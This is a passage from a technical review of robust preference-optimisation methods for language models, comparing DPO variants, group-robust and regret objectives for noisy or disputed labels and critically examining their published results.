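However, FA-DPO has to learn ε and p from the same labels. If 60% of the labels in some part of the data favour response A, that fits both p = 60% with no flips and p = 90% with a flip rate of 37.5%. Only the assumed form of the two models distinguishes these explanations. As Luo and colleagues point out, FA-DPO is consistent only if its model of the flips is correct. We would also expect long, complicated responses in hard but valid pairs, so a method that has learned to discount long responses may discount the proof as well.

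A separate reward model gives another estimate of which response is better. Liu and colleagues use one to illustrate three kinds of pair, in which the reward model disagrees with the label, scores the two responses about equally, or agrees with the label. They don't use these scores in training. As a rough calculation, suppose a reward model picks the better response 85% of the time and 10% of the labels are flipped. It would disagree with 85% of the flipped labels and 15% of the others, so only 39% of its disagreements would be with flipped labels. Counting only the disagreements that RW-DPO also flags would raise this to 64% if the two methods' errors were independent, but would catch only 26% of the flips. Models trained on similar data probably share many errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

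A reward model could keep the long proof from being mistaken for a mislabelled pair if it can judge proofs better than the policy can. If it was trained on majority preferences, it can't do the same for the tactful answer, because its agreement with the policy would reflect those preferences rather than an error in the label.

### Training for the worst-off group

When groups are known, training can compare their average losses and needn't judge each pair separately. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do this for DPO. (They abbreviate their method to GRPO, which now more often stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement-learning method.) Their objective is to minimise the largest group loss:

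min over π of max over g of L_g(π),

where L_g is the average DPO loss on the pairs from group g. This is DRO with an ambiguity set that contains all mixtures of the groups. The prompt includes the group's name or description, so the policy can learn to answer different groups differently.

In each step, the algorithm

1. draws a pair at random from the whole dataset and notes its group g,
2. multiplies that group's weight α_g by exp(η · (N/N_g) · ℓ) and rescales all the weights to sum to one, and
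3. updates the policy with the pair's gradient, multiplied by α_g · N/N_g.

N is the number of pairs in the dataset, N_g the number from group g, and η a step size. A small group comes up less often, but the factor N/N_g compensates for this. On average, the logarithm of a group's weight therefore rises by η times its average loss in each step, before rescaling. (One passage in the paper omits the minus sign from the loss, which would favour the best-fitted groups. The convergence result requires a non-negative loss, so this is evidently a slip.)

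Group weights depend on accumulated losses, so a lasting difference in loss between groups has a growing effect. If two groups start with equal weights and their losses always differ by 0.5, with η = 0.01, the worse group has 62% of the weight after 100 steps and 99% after 1,000. A few mislabelled pairs have much less effect. If 1% of a group's pairs are flipped and have m = −3, while the others have m = 1, the flipped pairs raise the group's average loss by only 0.03. KL weighting at τ = 1 would give each flipped pair 15 times the weight of an ordinary one.

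Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method on small synthetic datasets with two groups. It had a lower worst-group loss than both plain DPO and a version that only corrects for group size. The advantage was smaller when the groups differed only in size, since the size correction already handles that.

They then trained Gemma 2B to predict survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a squared loss in place of the DPO loss. The group-robust version improved the worst group's loss and accuracy and narrowed the gap between groups. The two groups that gained weight were already the least accurate before preference training. If the groups are numbered in the order the countries are listed, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data. In that case, weighting by group size alone would have missed the problem.

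The survey experiment doesn't test how the method responds to noisy labels. The chosen response was always a country's most popular answer, and the rejected one was a random alternative. This removes disagreement within each country from the data, so an answer picked by 40% of people becomes as definite a target as one picked by 90%.

### Finding the groups first

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) covers the case where the groups are unrecorded but each annotator's labels can be linked. The method starts with several reward models and alternates between assigning each annotator to the model that best explains their choices and training each model on its own annotators' labels. Reinforcement learning then updates the policy, each time to benefit the group with the lowest average reward at that point. All groups share one policy that receives no group information, so a real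 conflict between them forces a compromise.

In the experiments, a single reward model predicted a minority's preferences no better than chance when the majority was only twice as large. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, who were divided into two groups with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, the reward model's accuracy was 67% for the first and 70% for the second. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy was 73% for the first and 49% for the second, and at ten to one it was 72% and 42%.

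The next table compares the full method with reinforcement learning from a single reward model. It gives win rates against the original model, Tulu 2 7B, on three datasets with two groups each. Group B is the minority in the last row.

| Training | 1, group A | 1, group B | 2, group A | 2, group B | 3, group A | 3, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
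| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

For group B, MaxMin-RLHF's win rate is 10 to 15 points higher than the last row's. But its reward models appear to have been trained on groups of equal size, so the middle row is the fairer comparison, and MaxMin-RLHF leads that row by 2 to 8 points. All six comparisons favour the method, which is encouraging, but the result is far from precise because the test used only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 7 points.

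The clustering test was also easy. Chakraborty and colleagues set the algorithm to look for two groups, which was the correct number, and the simulated annotators followed written descriptions of what to prefer. The algorithm put every annotator in the correct cluster after four iterations. Real annotators may agree with one group about tone and another about length, and they make mistakes.

### When the worst-off group is also the noisiest

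Randomly flipped labels raise the lowest loss a group can reach, which leads a worst-group objective to give that group more weight. Suppose 95% of each of two groups prefer response A, but 30% of the second group's labels are flipped. Only 68% of its labels then favour A. The lowest possible average loss is 0.20 for the clean group and 0.63 for the noisy one. Even with a policy that fits each group perfectly, the weights keep shifting towards the noisy group, although more training cannot lower its loss.

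If one prediction has to serve both groups, the choice of objective also changes what the policy learns. Here, a group's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss possible for that group.

| Objective, groups of equal size | Probability of preferring A | Regret, clean group | Regret, noisy group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 82% | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Worst-group loss | 68% | 0.22 | 0 |
| Worst-group regret | 83% | 0.07 | 0.07 |

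Minimising the worst-group loss fits the noisy labels exactly and ignores the clean ones. Minimising the largest regret avoids this because regret excludes the loss that no policy could remove. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) proves the same point for squared loss with one noiseless and one noisy distribution, where the worst regret is 0.21 for DRO and 0.03 for the regret method. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) draws the same distinction between regret and the group DRO objective.

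Some experimental support comes from outside preference training. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) tested a faster, regret-based method on the CelebA photographs. The method had lower worst-group regret than group DRO when the groups had different levels of added noise, but did slightly worse without the added noise.

Applying regret to a language model would require estimating each group's lowest possible loss. A separate model trained on each group could provide the estimate, but it should be evaluated on held-out pairs, because a large model can memorise flipped labels and make a noisy group look easy to fit. Regret also doesn't protect against consistent mistakes. If a whole group misreads the guidelines in the same way, its labels are predictable and its lowest possible loss is small, so the method treats the misreading as a preference.

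MaxMin-RLHF has a related weakness because it compares average rewards. Bradley–Terry choices determine each group's rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so which group counts as worst-off is partly arbitrary unless something puts the rewards on a common scale. Random flips also shrink the estimated reward difference between the two responses, from 2.94 to 0.75 in the example above. If both groups' rewards start from zero, the noisy group's improvements look small, so it may keep receiving the updates.

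### Noise to remove or a preference to respect

These methods are based on different assumptions about what a disputed label means. FA-DPO assumes that a general model of human intention produces the true labels, and that distraction, tampering or another outside cause then corrupts a few. On this view, learning from a disputed label makes the policy worse for everybody. Chakraborty and colleagues reject the assumption of a single true reward because it can suppress the opinions of minorities. On their view, removing a disputed label may remove some evidence that a minority exists.

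Annotators may disagree about one pair because someone made a mistake and about another because their preferences differ. Calling Sydney the capital of Australia is an error in any culture, whereas reasonable people can differ about how blunt criticism should be. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* makes this distinction, but few datasets keep the annotator records needed to apply it. Even in MultiPref, which has several labels per pair, the 39% disagreement rate doesn't show how much of the disagreement was error.

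Better flip detection could make the conflict worse. Suppose an unrecorded minority provides 10% of the labels, always disagrees with the majority, and has its labels flagged as often as flipped ones. At the detection rates measured in the language-model run, deleting the flagged pairs would reduce the minority's share from 10% to about 8%. At the rates from the simulation with clear-cut flips, it would fall to 0.6%.

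Developers could find out how serious this risk is for a given dataset with a small relabelling study. They would send a few hundred flagged pairs, along with some unflagged ones for comparison, back to the original annotators without showing them their earlier answers. If most annotators change their answers on the flagged pairs, the labels were probably slips or close calls, and a lower weight is reasonable. If most repeat their choice and can explain it, the developers should look for a group that the data doesn't record.

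## Which methods limit the influence of outliers, and how well do they work?

Under plain DPO, a pair keeps a gradient coefficient close to 1 when the model assigns a much higher implicit reward to the rejected response than to the preferred one. Methods for limiting the influence of such pairs range from adjusting every pair's coefficient by the same constant to reversing individual labels.

### One flip rate for every pair

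Conservative DPO, or cDPO (Mitchell, 2023), is a form of label smoothing. It assumes that a share ε of the labels is wrong and mixes the loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite one:

(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) + ε · ℓ(−m).

This gives a gradient coefficient of σ(−m) − ε. Robust DPO, or rDPO (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024), subtracts the second term instead of adding it, and rescales the result:

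[(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

Its coefficient is σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε), so rDPO pulls harder on every pair than plain DPO does.

Only rDPO gets the preferences right on average. rDPO's extra constant pushes correctly labelled pairs the right way and flipped pairs the wrong way. If ε is the true flip rate and the flips are random, the net effect is to restore exactly the signal that the flips removed. Suppose again that annotators favour response A 95% of the time and that 20% of the labels are then flipped, so that 77% of the recorded labels favour A. With unlimited data, plain DPO gives A a probability of 77%, rDPO gives 95%, and cDPO gives 66% because it in effect flips the labels a second time.

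Neither cDPO nor rDPO does much to limit the influence of a single outlier. At ε = 0.2, the gradient coefficient of a strongly contradicted pair approaches 0.8 under cDPO and 1.33 under rDPO.

A third version puts the flip rate inside the logarithm:

−log[(1 − ε) · σ(m) + ε · σ(−m)].

This is the exact likelihood for random flips. Copas proposed it for binary data in 1988, and FA-DPO uses it with a separate ε for each pair. It recovers the 95% in the example, like rDPO, but its coefficient is

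(1 − 2ε) · σ(m) · σ(−m) / [(1 − ε) · σ(m) + ε · σ(−m)],

which falls to zero as the margin becomes very negative. At m = −3 and ε = 0.2 it is 0.12, compared with 0.95 for plain DPO. Once the model allows for flips, a flip is the likeliest explanation of a very surprising label, and the pair has little left to teach.

### Absorbing, discarding and capping

R3M (Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gives each pair its own correction term. As *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* describes it, R3M adds a shift δ to the margin and penalises the size of the shift. For one pair the problem is to minimise ℓ(m + δ) + κδ over δ ≥ 0, where κ is the price of shifting. The best shift is zero as long as σ(−m) is below κ. Beyond that point, δ grows just enough to hold the coefficient at κ, so R3M's coefficient is

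min(σ(−m), κ).

R3M's shift absorbs an outlier pair's excess loss, but the pair still influences training. Luo and colleagues also note that R3M's theory requires the share of corrupted pairs to approach zero as the dataset grows, and there is no reason to expect annotators' error rate to fall as they label more pairs.

ROPO discards the pairs that the model fits worst. It learns a non-negative weight for each pair while keeping the total weight fixed. If no weight may exceed 1, the total loss is lowest when the best-fitted pairs get full weight and the rest get none. A pair then keeps its ordinary coefficient while it is retained and has a coefficient of zero once it is discarded, much as in DORO. ROPO combines this filter with a loss designed for noisy labels.

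wDPO (2026) caps extreme losses, a step that statisticians call winsorising. What a cap does depends on where it applies. With a hard cap on the loss, a pair above the cap contributes a constant, so its gradient is zero. A cap on the coefficient leaves the pair with a fixed pull, as in R3M.

### Hölder-DPO and the claim to be the only redescending method

Hölder-DPO, the method of Fujisawa and colleagues, replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with powers of the label's probability. For n pairs it minimises

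−((1 + γ)/n) · Σ σ(m_i)^γ + (γ/n) · Σ σ(m_i)^(1 + γ),

where γ controls how quickly the method gives up on a contradicted pair. Differentiating gives the coefficient

γ(1 + γ) · σ(m)^γ · σ(−m)².

At the default γ = 2, this is proportional to the square of Dr. DPO's coefficient at β′ = 1, σ(m) · σ(−m).

The table compares the methods discussed so far. Each value is divided by the method's own coefficient at m = 0, because Adam-type optimisers largely cancel constant factors.

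| Method | Coefficient, up to a constant | m = 3 | m = −1 | m = −3 | m = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−m) | 0.09 | 1.46 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | σ(−m) − ε | −0.51 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 2.67 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 0.46 | 1.28 | 1.54 | 1.60 |
| R3M, κ = 0.6 | min(σ(−m), κ) | 0.09 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Exact likelihood, ε = 0.2 | See above | 0.12 | 1.09 | 0.40 | 0.0005 |
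| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | σ(m) · σ(−m) | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | σ(m)² · σ(−m)² | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.03 | Practically 0 |

On this scale, cDPO actually gives contradicted pairs more influence than plain DPO does, and rDPO gives them less.

Fujisawa and colleagues claim that no earlier method, including Dr. DPO, is redescending. The table contradicts this. Dr. DPO's coefficient goes to zero as the margin goes to minus infinity, and their definition uses the same limit, so a difference in definitions can't explain the disagreement.

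Fujisawa and colleagues report the same limit for Dr. DPO as for DPO, probably because their general formula for the influence function takes the gradient of a method's loss on the flipped pairs alone. That works for losses that are plain averages, but Dr. DPO's loss is the logarithm of an average. For a single pair, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, −β′ log exp(−ℓ/β′) = ℓ, which leaves the plain DPO loss. In training, however, the average runs over the whole batch, and a flipped pair gets less weight because the other pairs fit better. Their theorem for Hölder-DPO contains the factor σ(m)^γ · σ(−m), which is Dr. DPO's coefficient at β′ = 1/γ.

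The second factor of σ(−m) in the coefficient above comes from an approximation. Hölder-DPO replaces the Hölder divergence's integral over all possible data with an average over the training pairs. If we instead sum over both possible labels of each pair, the loss has its minimum at the true share of labels. With nine labels out of ten for response A, the model would settle at a 90% preference for A, as in plain DPO. With the approximation, the best margin is log 9/(2 − γ) for γ below 2 and infinite at γ = 2. So at the default setting, as in Dr. DPO at β′ = 1, even a small majority for A drives the margin up without limit. Fujisawa and colleagues list the coarse approximation as a limitation. They also state that their idea of robustness treats the majority opinion as the target and deviating minorities as noise, and they recommend distributionally robust methods where minority views matter.

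Hölder-DPO also estimates the share of bad labels. Written out, the estimate is

1 − mean(p^γ) · mean(p) / mean(p^(1 + γ)), with p = σ(m).

If a share ε of the pairs has p = 0 and all the others have the same p, the estimate is exactly ε. Any other variation in p also counts as contamination. When half the pairs have p = 95% and half have p = 60%, the estimate is 9% even if no labels are flipped. The estimate of about 25% for Anthropic's HH data therefore probably includes hard pairs and close calls. Many of the examples that Hölder-DPO removed from that dataset were faulty, though, because the prompt called for a refusal and both responses supplied the information.

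The experimental results support the method. Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40% of the training labels in OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, and had GPT-4 compare the trained models' answers with the dataset's preferred ones.

| Method | Ministral 8B | NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Dr. DPO comes second on both models, as we would expect if it is also redescending. Running it at β′ = 0.5, which matches the factor in the theorem for γ = 2, would show how much of Hölder-DPO's lead comes from the new loss rather than from stronger down-weighting.

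Hölder-DPO detected mislabelled pairs almost perfectly on Golden HH, where GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses. In a film-review task with 40% of pairs flipped, 93% of the pairs it identified as flipped were correctly identified. Mislabels are unusually easy to detect in both datasets, because the researchers had removed review pairs with nearly equal sentiment scores, and GPT-4's answers presumably stand out from the older responses. Even so, the method estimated the flip rate in the review task as 24% at γ = 2. At γ = 6 the estimate was close to the true 40%, but only 83% of the identified pairs were flipped.

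Plain DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the HH data with the detected pairs removed both did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the original data.

### PLC-DPO: a separate flip rate for each pair

PLC-DPO softly sorts each pair into three states: correct, flipped and tied. It standardises the margin m to z = (m − μ)/s, using a running mean μ and standard deviation s. The scores of the three states are z/τ₁, −z/τ₁ and −|z|/τ₂, each plus a constant, where τ₁ and τ₂ are fixed temperatures. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The correct state uses the ordinary loss ℓ(m), the flipped state uses the reversed loss ℓ(−m), and the tied state uses the larger of the two, which discourages a large margin in either direction.

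PLC-DPO then mixes this corrected loss with the plain DPO loss. The share w of the corrected loss rises after a warm-up, grows with the confidence of the sorting, and never exceeds 0.85 in the default recipe. When the policy contradicts the label, the terms combine into a simple coefficient:

σ(−m) − w · q_flip,

where q_flip is the weight of the flipped state. This is cDPO with a separate flip rate for each pair. (For a positive margin, the weight of the tied state is added to q_flip.)

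Under this formula, PLC-DPO reverses a pair only when its margin m is unusually low compared with the others and still small in absolute terms. At m = −3, σ(−m) is 0.95, so the coefficient can't fall below 0.10 and the pair still pulls the model towards its label. Near m = 0, the coefficient can reach −0.35, which pushes the model away from the label. Such reversals are common in practice because *PLC-DPO* uses β = 0.01, which keeps margins small.

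Because the method subtracts the mean margin, it can also treat a pair as flipped when the policy agrees with the label. If the average margin is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.3, a pair with m = 0.1 has z = −1 and counts as a likely flip. In a test that corrupted 5% of the labels, all on hard pairs, "flipped" was the most likely state for 26% of all pairs. The corrupted pairs had a lower average q_flip than the others (0.07 against 0.28), probably because the model already contradicted their original labels, so flipping the labels made them agree with the model. The method distinguished flipped pairs much better when the flips were random. At a flip rate of 20%, the average q_flip was 0.47 for flipped pairs and 0.20 for the rest.

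### RW-DPO's weight update

RW-DPO gives each pair a reliability weight w between 0 and 1 and puts it inside the logarithm:

−log[w · σ(m) + (1 − w) · σ(−m)].

This is the exact likelihood from above with a separate flip rate, 1 − w, for each pair. The coefficient is

(2w − 1) · σ(m) · σ(−m) / [w · σ(m) + (1 − w) · σ(−m)].

The coefficient equals plain DPO's σ(−m) at w = 1, zero at w = ½, and −σ(m) at w = 0, which trains on the reversed label. For any fixed w below 1, the coefficient goes to zero as the model's preference contradicts the label more strongly, so the method is redescending for every pair with w below 1.

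Without a penalty, the best fit would reverse every label that the policy contradicts, so RW-DPO penalises low weights. As a function of −log w, the penalty starts with slope λ and gradually flattens. Once w falls to a saturation weight w_sat, lowering it further adds no penalty.

1. Train with plain DPO for the first 7% of the updates.
2. For each new batch, estimate the typical spread s of the margins from the 2,000 most recent pairs and compute z = m/s. The mean is not subtracted, so a negative z always means that the policy contradicts the label.
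3. Compute the agreement g = 2σ(z) − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. If g is zero or positive, set w = 1.
4. If g is negative, compute the current slope of the penalty, v = max(0, λ + (log w)/a), starting from w = 1. The constant a is chosen so that v reaches zero at w_sat.
5. Replace w with v(1 − g)/(2|g|(1 + v)), or with 1 if that is smaller. If v is zero, set w = 0.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until w stops changing, then update the policy with the coefficient above, using the original margin m.

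A pair starts to lose weight when z falls below −c, where the cut c sets λ = exp(c) − 1. For a pair at z = −3, with c = 1 and w_sat = 0.3, the weight falls through 0.67, 0.56, 0.50, 0.44, 0.37 and 0.24 to 0, which reverses the label. The penalty flattens as the weight falls, so each further reduction adds less to it.

For their language model, Luo and colleagues chose c = 0.85 and w_sat = 0.005. With these settings, the weight of the same pair stops at 0.57, and no weight can fall below 0.54. A pair at this minimum has about 8% of its normal influence on training when its margin is near zero. RW-DPO therefore reversed no labels in the runs below, and it differs from PLC-DPO more than their shared idea of relabelling suggests.

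The theory covers the reversing version. Luo and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, the estimated direction and weights converge to the true ones even when a fixed share of labels is flipped, provided the initial fit points in roughly the right direction. They acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't extend to the settings they used for the language model.

### Five methods on the same flipped labels

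Luo and colleagues also tested four other methods in the runs where they counted RW-DPO's flags, which used Qwen 2.5 1.5B and randomly flipped UltraFeedback labels. rDPO and cDPO received the true flip rate. Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, then compared each method's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with plain DPO on the original labels. A win rate of 50% means a method did as well as DPO without added flips. The figures are averages over three runs, each with two passes over the data. The last column gives accuracy on held-out pairs with their original labels.

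| Method | 0% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | Accuracy, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 65.3 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 66.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 64.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 61.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 61.2 |

With 30% of preference labels flipped, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO beat plain DPO by about 20 points, far more than the standard deviation between runs, which was at most 2.9 points. The difference between the two methods is too small to tell which is better, and RW-DPO's apparent improvement with more flips is within the noise.

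The stability of RW-DPO and PLC-DPO depends on the length of training. After one pass, raising the share of flipped labels from 10% to 30% lowered RW-DPO's score from 46.2 to 31.6 and PLC-DPO's from 44.8 to 32.6, while plain DPO's fell less, from 33.6 to 26.4. Both methods use the policy's own margins to judge labels, and these margins carry little information early in training.

### Why do flipped labels beat clean ones?

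If two models differ only in how well they cope with flipped labels, the one trained with 30% of labels flipped should not beat the one trained on the original labels. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO also win when no labels are flipped (first column of the table), so something else contributes to their advantage.

One reason may be that the original labels aren't clean by the judge's standard. *PLC-DPO* reports that Skywork-Reward-V2 disagrees with 22.9% of the labels on 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs. PLC-DPO's flip weight, q_flip, predicts these disagreements fairly well. In 78% of comparisons, a pair whose label the reward model disagrees with has a higher q_flip than a pair whose label it agrees with. The same reward model also judges the answers, so reversing the labels it disagrees with moves the policy towards answers it scores highly, even though the paper calls it independent and it played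 no part in training.

Plain DPO had also probably not finished learning. On the original labels, DPO trained for one pass won only 37.8% of comparisons against DPO trained for two. A third pass or a higher learning rate might have raised the baseline further, and both papers use one learning rate for all methods. The results for cDPO and rDPO fit this explanation. While all margins are close to zero, each correction only multiplies all coefficients by a single constant, which the optimiser largely cancels. After one pass, DPO, cDPO and rDPO were within 1.4 points of each other at every flip rate. In the second pass, their ranking followed how far each loss lets the policy move. rDPO, which never stops raising margins, moved ahead of DPO, and cDPO, which pushes margins back down once they pass log((1 − ε)/ε), fell behind.

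PLC-DPO and RW-DPO have the lowest accuracy on held-out labels in the table, so better learning of the labelled preferences can't explain their wins. cDPO has the highest accuracy and the lowest win rate. The drop in accuracy from 65.3% to about 61% is substantial, since chance is 50%. The judge prefers answers from PLC-DPO and RW-DPO for some other reason, which could be that they are longer or more detailed.

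PLC-DPO's success is also hard to explain, because its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than expected by chance. However, Luo and colleagues measured this on the final model, which may have memorised some flips. The PLC-DPO paper's own figures, accumulated over training, show a q_flip more than twice as high for flipped pairs as for the rest.

But the corrections may also help without identifying the flipped pairs. They are spread evenly between flipped and unflipped pairs, but not between high and low margins. cDPO, which treats all margins alike, lowered the win rate. PLC-DPO weakens or reverses the training signal from pairs with below-average margins, which strengthens the distinctions that the policy already makes. If those distinctions are mostly sound, this speeds up learning, but it makes the unsound ones harder to correct. A test on data without added flips supports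 this explanation. Removing the reversed loss reduced PLC-DPO's average win rate over four benchmarks from 59.0% to 51.6%. Mistakes already in UltraFeedback may account for part of that drop.

### PLC-DPO's own benchmark

*PLC-DPO* includes Dr. DPO and ROPO in a larger comparison across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It compares each method with plain DPO trained on the same data, with no flips added, and again uses Skywork-Reward-V2 as the judge.

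| Method | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar | ORPO-mix | All 57 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 45.4 | 78.9 | 49.2 | 48.1 | 55.5 | 36.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2 | 52.7 | 48.5 | 49.2 | 50.3 | 37.6 |
| ROPO | 59.6 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 48.9 | 46.7 | 12.7 |
| PLC-DPO | 60.7 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 60.5 | 41.2 |

PLC-DPO's lead comes from two datasets, and on two others, Nectar and ORPO-mix, it is no better than plain DPO. Its large gain on HH-Golden is hard to attribute to corrected labels, because the preferred responses in that dataset come from GPT-4 and most of the labels should already be right. Faster learning seems a more likely explanation there too.

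rDPO's second place is doubtful. Outside HH-Golden its average is about 47%, and it isn't clear which method the researchers ran. Their list of baselines attributes rDPO to a paper on separating length from quality, while their discussion of related work cites Chowdhury and colleagues for the noise correction.

Dr. DPO's results are close to 50% everywhere, which may reflect the settings more than the method. With β = 0.01, two pairs whose log-ratios differ by 50 have losses that differ by about 0.25. At β′ = 1, one pair gets only 1.3 times the weight of the other, so Dr. DPO hardly differs from plain DPO. Wu and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their main experiment. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO standardise their margins and are much less sensitive to the choice of β. A fair test of Dr. DPO at β = 0.01 would need a lower β′.

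The next table adds random flips to two of the datasets, with Qwen 2.5 7B and the average of three tests.

| Training data | rDPO | Dr. DPO | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, 0% flips | 48.3 | 46.2 | 25.9 | 50.0 |
| Nectar, 20% flips | 44.4 | 51.8 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Nectar, 30% flips | 48.1 | 54.3 | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| ORPO-mix, 0% flips | 50.0 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 50.9 |
| ORPO-mix, 20% flips | 40.2 | 50.6 | 62.0 | 60.5 |
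| ORPO-mix, 30% flips | 41.5 | 51.9 | 68.7 | 69.5 |

The comparison is against plain DPO trained on the same flipped labels, so the numbers rise mostly because DPO gets worse. With many flips, ROPO and PLC-DPO perform about equally well, and discarding suspicious pairs works as well as reversing them. They differ on unflipped Nectar data, where ROPO loses three out of four comparisons, probably because it discards pairs that the model needs.

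PLC-DPO also copes well with random labels on pairs of equally scored responses. When these pairs made up 30% of the training data, it won 68.5% of comparisons against DPO trained on the same data, up from 58.3% without them. However, its sorting of pairs is only weakly sensitive to disagreement between people. On MultiPref, the average weight of the tied state was 0.08 for unanimous pairs and 0.10 for pairs that most annotators called a tie.

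The size of these gains depends on the judge. For PLC-DPO on Qwen 2.5 7B, Skywork-Reward-V2 gave a win rate of 76.9% on Vicuna, a set of 80 prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 61.3% on the same answers. On 200 prompts from AlpacaEval 2, the win rates with Claude as judge were 56.8% for PLC-DPO and 56.5% for ROPO. The improvement over plain DPO holds under both judges, but the lead over ROPO shrinks to 0.3 points on the larger test. Vicuna results also vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 7 points for PLC-DPO over three seeds.

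### What random flips leave untested

All these language-model results come from experiments with random flips or unaltered data. Luo and colleagues also tested random flips in simulations with a linear model, where they could compare the estimated parameters with the true ones. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, plain DPO's parameters had a relative error of 0.63, against 0.38 for RW-DPO and 0.39 for the exact likelihood with a single flip rate. But the direction of the parameters, which determines how the model ranks responses, was about equally accurate for all methods, at 0.37 to 0.39 radians from the true direction. Random flips therefore mainly shrink the margins between responses, and the robust methods mainly correct this shrinkage.

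Label flips that depend on a feature of the pair can also change the learned direction, and the methods help less against them. With skewed features, the average angle was 0.59 for plain DPO and 0.57 for RW-DPO, the best method tested. All the methods start from a fit to the same misleading labels, and at a flip rate of 40% none did noticeably better than plain DPO.

Simple trimming also did well in the simulations when the errors were obvious. When only clear-cut pairs were flipped, logistic regression that discards the worst-fitted pairs flagged 94% of the flips and 0.4% of the other pairs, about the same as RW-DPO. PLC-DPO flagged 99% of the flips but also 15% of the other pairs, and a method with a shift for each pair, like R3M, flagged 99% and 35% respectively. Trimming did much worse when no pairs were flipped, with a relative error of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for plain DPO and 0.18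 for RW-DPO.

In each of these comparisons, the researchers were testing their own method. Luo and colleagues came closest to an outside check when they ran PLC-DPO with its published settings and confirmed that it beats plain DPO. They did not run Dr. DPO, ROPO or Hölder-DPO on the language model, and PLC-DPO's benchmark doesn't include Hölder-DPO either. So nobody has yet compared the redescending losses with the relabelling methods at settings that suit both. The largest model in any of the tests had 12 billion parameters.

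## Can a method guard against distribution shift without reweighting whole pairs?

KLDPO is sensitive to wrong labels because its adversary can shift weight from well-fitted pairs to badly fitted ones. Several methods keep the worst-case objective but limit the adversary to changing, for example, the label of a pair, the order of a list or the representation of a prompt. Most of these methods leave the weight of each pair unchanged.

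### Uncertainty about the label alone

Suppose the adversary may flip each pair's label with a probability ε of at most ρ. Since ℓ(−m) − ℓ(m) = m, the expected loss of a pair is

(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) + ε · ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + ε · m.

If the margin is positive, the adversary does the most damage with ε = ρ. If it is negative, flipping the label would lower the loss, so the adversary leaves it alone. The worst-case loss is therefore

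ℓ(m) + ρ · max(m, 0).

*TPO* derives this loss for the part of its method that deals with labels. The gradient coefficient is σ(−m) − ρ for a positive margin and σ(−m) for a negative one. It reaches zero at

m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ),

which is about 2.2 at ρ = 0.1. Plain DPO has no finite best margin for a single pair, but here the model stops once it gives the label a probability of 1 − ρ. If ρ is one half or more, the best margin is zero.

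This is the same as label smoothing, the method used in cDPO, on pairs that the model ranks as labelled, and the same as plain DPO on pairs that it ranks the other way. A flipped pair therefore keeps its full coefficient while the correctly labelled pairs lose part of theirs. The table shows this for the earlier ten-pair example, where nine pairs have m = 1 and the flipped pair has m = −3.

| Flip probability ρ | Best margin for one pair | Flipped pair's share of the summed coefficients |
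|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | Infinite | 28% |
| 0.05 | 2.9 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 39% |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 61% |

The flipped pair's share of the total influence on the model grows only because the other pairs are approaching their best margin. Its own influence doesn't grow. By contrast, a total-variation adversary with ρ = 0.1 can move a tenth of all the weight onto one pair, which in a dataset of 10,000 pairs multiplies that pair's weight by about 1,000.

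This restriction matters less when all the labels concern one comparison. If 90% of them favour response A, the label-flipping adversary lowers the model's preference for A to 90% × (1 − ρ), or 81% at ρ = 0.1. The total-variation adversary lowers it to 80% at the same ρ. Neither adversary reverses the majority preference, but both can erase a narrow one. If 55% of the labels favour A, the label-flipping adversary leaves the model indifferent at ρ = 0.1.

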